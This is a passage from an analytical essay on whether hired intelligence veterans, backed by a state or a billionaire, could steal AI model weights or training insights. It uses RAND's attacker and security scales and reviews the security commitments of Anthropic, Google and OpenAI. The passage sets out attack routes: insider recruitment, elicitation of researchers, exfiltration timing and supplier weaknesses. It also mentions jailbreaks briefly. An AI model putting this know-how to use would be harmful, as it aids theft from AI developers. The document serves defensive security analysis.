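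**Eavesdropping.** RAND's category ranges from a person listening at the next table to a tap on an internet cable. Anyone can build a basic laser microphone, which picks up conversations from a distance, with a few dollars' worth of parts. A private client could therefore hire investigators to listen to one office. Investigators and hackers can't easily intercept traffic between a company's offices in different countries, because that usually takes an agency's signals access.

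**Armed break-in.** Hiring hackers doesn't help with this, but hiring criminals may. Robbers once overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. But stealing whatever equipment is nearest is much easier than finding the right servers and getting usable weights from them. RAND notes that people with the training for such a raid are easier to trace to whoever sent them. A government can deny involvement and protect itself from arrest, which a billionaire can't.

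Intelligence services can prepare agents to apply for jobs long before they choose a target. Many companies select staff by similar criteria, so a well-prepared agent needs only small adjustments to apply to a particular one. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who passed information to the Soviet Union. A rich client could pay a talented engineer to apply to an AI company, but anyone good enough to get the job could also earn a great deal honestly. The client would also have to wait, perhaps for years, while the engineer gained enough trust to be useful.

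**Organisational leverage.** An investor or donor can use a financial relationship to gain access, for instance by pressing a company to work with a partner that then needs its data. This may suit a billionaire better than a spy agency, because a billionaire has a believable reason to invest. Leading AI developers raise billions, so $10 million buys no influence over one of them, though it might buy a good deal over a small supplier. RAND's recommended defences against OC4 include vetting investors.

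**Approved access** means that the company's leaders knowingly let the attacker in. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI could use to monitor internet traffic with a court's authorisation. A state can issue similar orders to companies on its territory, but a private client can only offer money, which a rich company's executives have little reason to accept.

### Three clients with similar money

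Suppose a mid-tier state hires 30 veterans for a year at an assumed salary of $300,000 each. That costs $9 million, nearly the whole budget of an OC4 operation. The state adds about 70 people from its own intelligence service, which brings the team to OC4 size. In a second case, the state also spends $20 million on exploits, for a total of $29 million. In a third, a billionaire with the same $29 million hires the same veterans but has no state backing.

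No expert panel has scored such clients. The table gives rough estimates of where each of the seven routes would place a client on RAND's scale when the target is a company abroad. The estimates don't account for the AI advances of 2026.

| Route | State with 30 veterans | Same state, also buying exploits | Billionaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days at scale | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
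| Evading physical access controls | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Placing job candidates | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Organisational leverage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Organisationally approved access | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 18 | 13 |

RAND's own scores for these routes add up to 10 at OC3, 22 at OC4 and 34 at OC5, so the state with veterans is a little closer to OC4 than to OC3. Any of the estimates for the state and the billionaire could easily be wrong by a point. Even if every one were a point too low, the state would total 24 or 25, slightly above OC4 and well short of OC5, and the billionaire would total 20.

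The state should do better at ordinary hacking than on these seven routes. With experienced leaders, a hundred staff and a year, it could plausibly match an OC4 operation at ordinary hacking, provided the local staff understand what the veterans are doing and managers let the veterans do it. It may need longer than a year, since 30 people from different agencies must learn to work with each other and with their new colleagues.

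Spending another $20 million on exploits changes the estimates very little. At the highest markup, the money buys about 20 exploits for network equipment, which raises one score by one point. The main benefit is time, because the team can start work in the first month instead of waiting for its own developers, and it has replacements when a patch disables an exploit. On RAND's scores, the state would gain more from spending the money on agents and job candidates, because those abilities improve so much between OC3 and OC5. But the results would take years, and a government that hires foreigners to get quick results may not be willing to wait.

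The billionaire has three times the staff of an OC3 operation and 29 times its budget. But the $29 million has to cover much more than it does for the state, including investigators, linguists, analysts and servers, so less is left for exploits. Some sellers will refuse to deal with a private buyer. The veterans may also ask for more pay, because the police in their own countries could arrest them.

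Under a strict reading of RAND's definition, the billionaire stays at OC3, because OC4 includes state resources. But RAND counts an operation as OC4 if it is roughly comparable to the OC4 description. The billionaire's team might well match an OC4 operation at getting into an office network, which requires few of those resources, and still be no better than a criminal gang at listening to a foreign phone network.

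A billionaire might do better to recruit an insider than to rely on hackers. Bribery scores 4 at OC3 and 5 at OC5, so an attacker has a good chance with it even without state backing. RAND notes that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, and can tailor the story to an employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down. A former operator with no experience of recruiting agents would be the wrong person to make that approach.

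With $1 billion, the full OC5 budget, the billionaire could buy a large stock of exploits and perhaps a controlling share in one of the developer's suppliers, but not decades of accumulated access. The billionaire would also struggle to employ 1,000 people on a crime in secret, since any of them could go to the police.

Location can matter more than hiring. If the AI company keeps something worth stealing in a data centre in the mid-tier state, the government can use its domestic powers to get it. Giving the state OC5 scores for eavesdropping, physical controls, armed entry and approved access would raise its total from 18 to 27, above OC4. None of those extra points would come from hiring veterans.

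### What AI has changed since the experts gave their scores

RAND published the scores in 2024 as estimates of what was feasible at the time. It marked seven routes as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five routes specific to AI systems. It did not mark the routes that rely on zero-days, but those routes have since changed a great deal.

According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper by the AI policy research institute IAPS, reports of flaws found by AI were in single or double digits through most of 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 in open-source software in early 2026. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Even allowing for flaws that nobody can exploit or that the makers soon fix, a score of 2 for zero-days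 at scale at OC3 is probably too low now. A billionaire with ten good developers and a capable model could work on many products at once, which would have taken a much larger staff in 2024.

Researchers disagree about which attackers AI helps most. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that mid-tier attackers gain the most, and that AI has made attacks faster and cheaper without changing what they look like. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used RAND's OC steps to model nine kinds of attack by criminals and states. For each kind, they estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they tried, how often they succeeded and how much damage they did. In their model, AI raised the total risk in seven of the nine, but it did not consistently favour either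 weak or strong attackers.

Murray and colleagues used the more systematic method, but their results are less informative about a single client than they first appear. Their totals include harm from additional attackers and additional attempts, whereas a client who hires a team wants to know how much better that one team will be. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models, and language models playing experts supplied the rest. The work also predates Mythos Preview, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. CSIS's conclusion fits RAND's scores better, at least for hacking. An OC5 operation already scores 5 on many routes and can improve little, while a hired team has more room to improve and the experience to use AI well.

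AI also makes RAND's staff numbers a worse guide. Anthropic reports that techniques that used to distinguish the most dangerous attackers are spreading to many others. It finds that a more lasting difference is the software attackers build around a model, which lets the model carry out successive stages of an attack with very little human help. Ten people with good software of this kind may be able to do hacking work that would have taken a far larger team in 2024. A veteran who knows how a whole operation fits together could be especially valuable in designing that software. But Sperisen and colleagues found that AI helps beginners too, so the veteran's advantage may not last.

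Better hacking can help a client only up to a point. Suppose AI raised an OC3 attacker to OC5 level on all 15 routes of ordinary hacking and all five routes specific to AI systems. The attacker's total across the 38 routes would rise from 101 to 124, still below the 131 of an ordinary OC4 operation. Much of the difference would be in eavesdropping, physical access and human intelligence, where a state has the advantage.

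But a thief needs only one complete path to the weights. Against the average company in RAND's scoring, the billionaire's team could probably find one without help from an embassy or a phone company. The routes it lacks matter once a developer has closed most of the digital ones. In 2024, some of RAND's experts thought its recommended defences against OC3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that no company could yet meet its standard for stopping one.

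## What could such a team take from an AI developer?

A hired team could probably take some of an AI developer's ideas more easily than its model weights. Weights are large files that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. The ideas, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Researchers use them every day, so they turn up in code, documents, chat messages and conversations, and a researcher who resigns remembers many of them. The team may be able to steal some by listening to researchers, without hacking anything.

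### Weights and insights as targets

A thief who copies the weights has a finished model and can adapt it without doing the research behind it. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that someone with the weights can also remove most of the model's safeguards.

The hard part of stealing a model's weights is getting the file out. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill a two-terabyte file. A thief who can send out one megabyte a second without attracting attention would need 23 days to copy it. Even at the second of RAND's five levels of weight security, a developer keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, which rules out many simpler thefts.

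Insights vary much more in size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experts told them that an idea this important could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to pass on in conversation.

Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. Stealing an insight equal to a year of that progress would cut the computing power needed for a new model by almost two-thirds, and the thief could use the insight again on later models. But a rival may discover the same technique within weeks, in which case the thief gains very little.

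An insight is also useless to someone who can't act on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained competitive models with about a tenth of the computing power and budget of leading American ones, partly because of better techniques, but analysts estimate that it had still spent well over $500 million on hardware. A billionaire with no AI company would have to sell a stolen training method to someone who had the computers, data and engineers to use it. Such a client would gain more from the weights, although they are harder to steal. A state or company with its own AI laboratory may prefer the insights.

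### How RAND studied the theft of insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by correspondence, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. They also searched the literature for real cases. They added six routes that matter specifically for insights to RAND's 38 routes to model weights, for a total of 44.

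The six new routes are:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation, which spies call elicitation
- getting it from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Five of the six depend on seeing or hearing something a person can understand. A photograph of a whiteboard might contain a whole idea, but nobody could steal two terabytes of weights by looking at a screen.

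The experts rated human intelligence and the exploitation of weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of RAND's scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list routes that even amateurs could use, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and tampered software. These routes work mainly because the defender has made a mistake.

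The experts answered yes or no to whether each route was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought a route possible. It doesn't measure how likely an attempt is to succeed, so it isn't comparable with RAND's earlier scores for weights, and it doesn't show that an amateur has as good a chance as a spy agency. The study has no table of scores for each route, although the text refers readers to an appendix for one. Some human routes, such as planting a job candidate, must still be much harder for amateurs than others.

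The choice of experts may also have affected the result, since three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence and only one was an AI researcher. The panel probably knew more about how spies approach people than about which ideas are worth stealing. The main finding is still easy to believe, because a person can pass on an idea that fits into a few sentences in any conversation.

### Why recruiters may be more useful than hackers

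Someone skilled in elicitation steers an apparently innocent conversation so that the other person volunteers information. AI researchers are promising targets because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Conferences and the dinners afterward offer many opportunities.

An officer who leaves the agency keeps this skill and can use it without intercepted communications, a stock of exploits or a thousand colleagues. The resources of a top-priority state operation add very little when the target is an idea that one researcher can explain in ten minutes.

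A client who wants insights would therefore get more from officers who have recruited agents than from network operators. The officers will need an AI specialist to work out what to ask and recognise a valuable answer. Even then, they can get only what a researcher knows and is willing to discuss. If the client needs the exact settings of a training run, the team will probably have to get into a computer as well.

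Simply looking can be effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which security testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to capture sensitive information by sight. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. Much of what they saw would have been worthless to a rival AI developer, but the experiments show that the method needs little skill.

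Hiring a developer's former employees may be easier still. A client that owns an AI company can offer a researcher a better-paid job, and the researcher may pass on a technique without realising it is secret. AI developers, like intelligence agencies, cannot take back what departing staff have learned. Developers can remind them of their confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce when the new employer is a foreign state.

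### What changes at security levels 3, 4 and 5

RAND proposes five cumulative levels of security for insights, each meant to stop attackers at the corresponding level of RAND's attacker scale. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and letting people see only the groups they need.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how well this training recipe works with different data. At level 1 she can open the training team's files and read the whole recipe, and so can anyone who steals any employee's password. At level 2 a manager gives her a summary instead. A thief who takes over her account gets that summary and the data team's secrets, but not the recipe.

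At **Level 3**, computers enforce these habits as rules. Each group of secrets has a codename and a list of people who may see it. Someone on the training team prepares a summary for Dr Chen without the techniques. The system records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams. The company also bans personal devices and USB drives for this work and monitors staff for unusual behaviour.

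A hired team that breaks into the data team's computers now gets only part of what it wants. It has to find out which group holds the recipe and then reach someone inside that group. A recruited employee who asks other teams for their secrets will leave a trail. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, and a state with hired veterans is somewhat stronger than either. Given a year, it could plausibly get one group's secrets, but it would struggle to get every group's. A billionaire's team would have a worse chance and would probably do best to recruit someone who already has access to the recipe.

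An internal AI assistant with access to all the company's code can undermine these divisions, because it may reveal one team's methods to a member of another team or to an intruder using that person's account. At level 4 the company bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers.

At **Level 4**, each group of secrets has its own encryption keys, so an attacker with full control of every computer on the data team would learn nothing about the recipe beyond what the training team had shared. Two people must approve Dr Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit their publications for review. The company holds its most sensitive discussions in soundproof rooms.

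A hired team would probably stop at this level in most cases. Hacking one part of the company no longer gives access to the others, and the rules on travel and relationships make it harder to befriend a researcher unnoticed. The main exception is a recruit who already belongs to the right group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that detecting a planted employee remains difficult at this level. The hidden marks don't help much either if the recruit explains the idea in their own words.

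**Level 5** puts the teams in separate shielded buildings with no network between them. Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and security staff carry her summary across on a storage device. Researchers can't do this work from home, and the company may require some of them to live on site. An attacker needs a separate physical or human operation against each group of secrets. Running all of these is far beyond a hired team, although one well-placed recruit could still betray what their own group knows. RAND is cautious about this level too, saying only that it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

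These protections greatly limit collaboration, especially for researchers who need to combine ideas from several fields. Experts generally accepted both the security case for the strictest measures and their drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the trade was worth making. Secure buildings and staff vetting can also take years to arrange and may require government help, so a developer can't move to level 5 as soon as it notices a serious attacker.

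There are signs that developers are moving towards compartments. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its full internal risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises the full version to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited one to the rest. It explains that some of the information is sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows.

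### Which attackers do developers plan to stop?

Anthropic has given the most detailed answer, though its main policy no longer lists the attackers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the earlier list, from a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic wanted to be "highly protected" against most attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees to steal model weights. The list included state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and any insiders working for a state.

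That list excludes a state that hires veterans to target Anthropic specifically, but it includes a billionaire's team, which is much like a corporate espionage team, unless the team recruits a sophisticated insider. The July 2026 policy keeps the ASL-3 protections or better, so the old list is still a useful guide to which attackers Anthropic designed them to stop. Anthropic also covers weight protection in a separate compliance framework, published under an AI transparency law.

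Anthropic explained excluding insiders by the harm it expected from theft, not by how likely theft was. It mainly worried that large numbers of people might get help with weapons from a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions, than through stolen weights. That reasoning offers little reassurance about a single state taking a model for its own use.

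Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for more dangerous models, such as those that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons or automate the work of leading AI researchers. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading cyber powers, so developers following the recommendation would also try to stop a state that had hired veterans. But Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow it alone.

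Google's answer is similar for the private client. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, Google raised its standard for models that could be dangerously misused to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google therefore says it aims to defend against a billionaire's team, but apparently not against a state with hired veterans. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, an earlier version reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

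Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows Google to accept less than the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, an attacker could face the same weak defences at all of them.

OpenAI describes its defences but doesn't specify which outside attackers they should stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption of weights, approval by several people, detailed logs, staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. The list doesn't show whether OpenAI expects to withstand a state that has hired veterans. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of another OpenAI safety policy, asked the company to state which attackers it planned to resist and which it did not.

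OpenAI has since tightened its security for Astra, a model whose hacking ability may have reached the highest level in the company's safety policy. SecurityBrief Asia reports stronger protection and encryption for the weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. These measures should make theft harder, but they don't show how strong an attacker OpenAI expects.

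All these statements describe aims, but an attacker faces the defences actually in place. The statements also concern weights far more than insights, so a developer could meet its stated standard for weights and still lose a valuable training method through a conversation.

### Thefts, insiders and suppliers

Public information about attempted thefts is patchy. The critique of OpenAI's policy notes that the company has previously declined to disclose security incidents, so a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that nobody had tried.

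In one well-documented case, the US Department of Justice announced further charges in February 2025 against a Chinese national who had worked for a large American technology company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the allegation that he uploaded the company's technical information and left to start his own technology company. If the allegation is true, his job gave him the access he needed without a team of hackers or a foreign agency's infrastructure.

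State hackers also misuse AI developers' products, which is different from trying to steal weights or insights. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that over six months it had disrupted hacking operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups and others used its model Claude.

Some people would reply that a developer should worry more about its own employees and suppliers than about hired veterans. Peter Williams's theft from Trenchant supports this, since he used his own access rather than hacking. AI developers have many people in comparable positions. Developers also share information with cloud companies, code-hosting and chat services, contractors and outside testers, any of which may have weaker security than the developer.

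Such suppliers have already had security problems. In December 2022 attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models, with a malicious copy that extracted sensitive data from infected computers. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's AI coding assistant could expose code from customers' private files. Both cases involved the kind of software AI researchers use, though neither shows that anyone stole a leading developer's secrets. OpenAI plans to give outside partners recommended security controls for high-risk tests of Astra, presumably because its own precautions can't protect work on someone else's computers.

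*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These teams would be harder to resist because their employers sell cloud computing, and a developer that runs its models on a supplier's machines has to trust some of that supplier's staff.

The reply is largely right about insights, because an employee who already knows the secret doesn't need anyone to break in. It is less convincing about weights, because one disloyal employee may be unable to copy them without technical help if the developer requires several people to approve access. A hired team could provide that help and could also look for the supplier with the weakest defences. The most valuable veteran for a client to hire may be one who can tell whether the easiest way in is through a person,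 a supplier or a computer.
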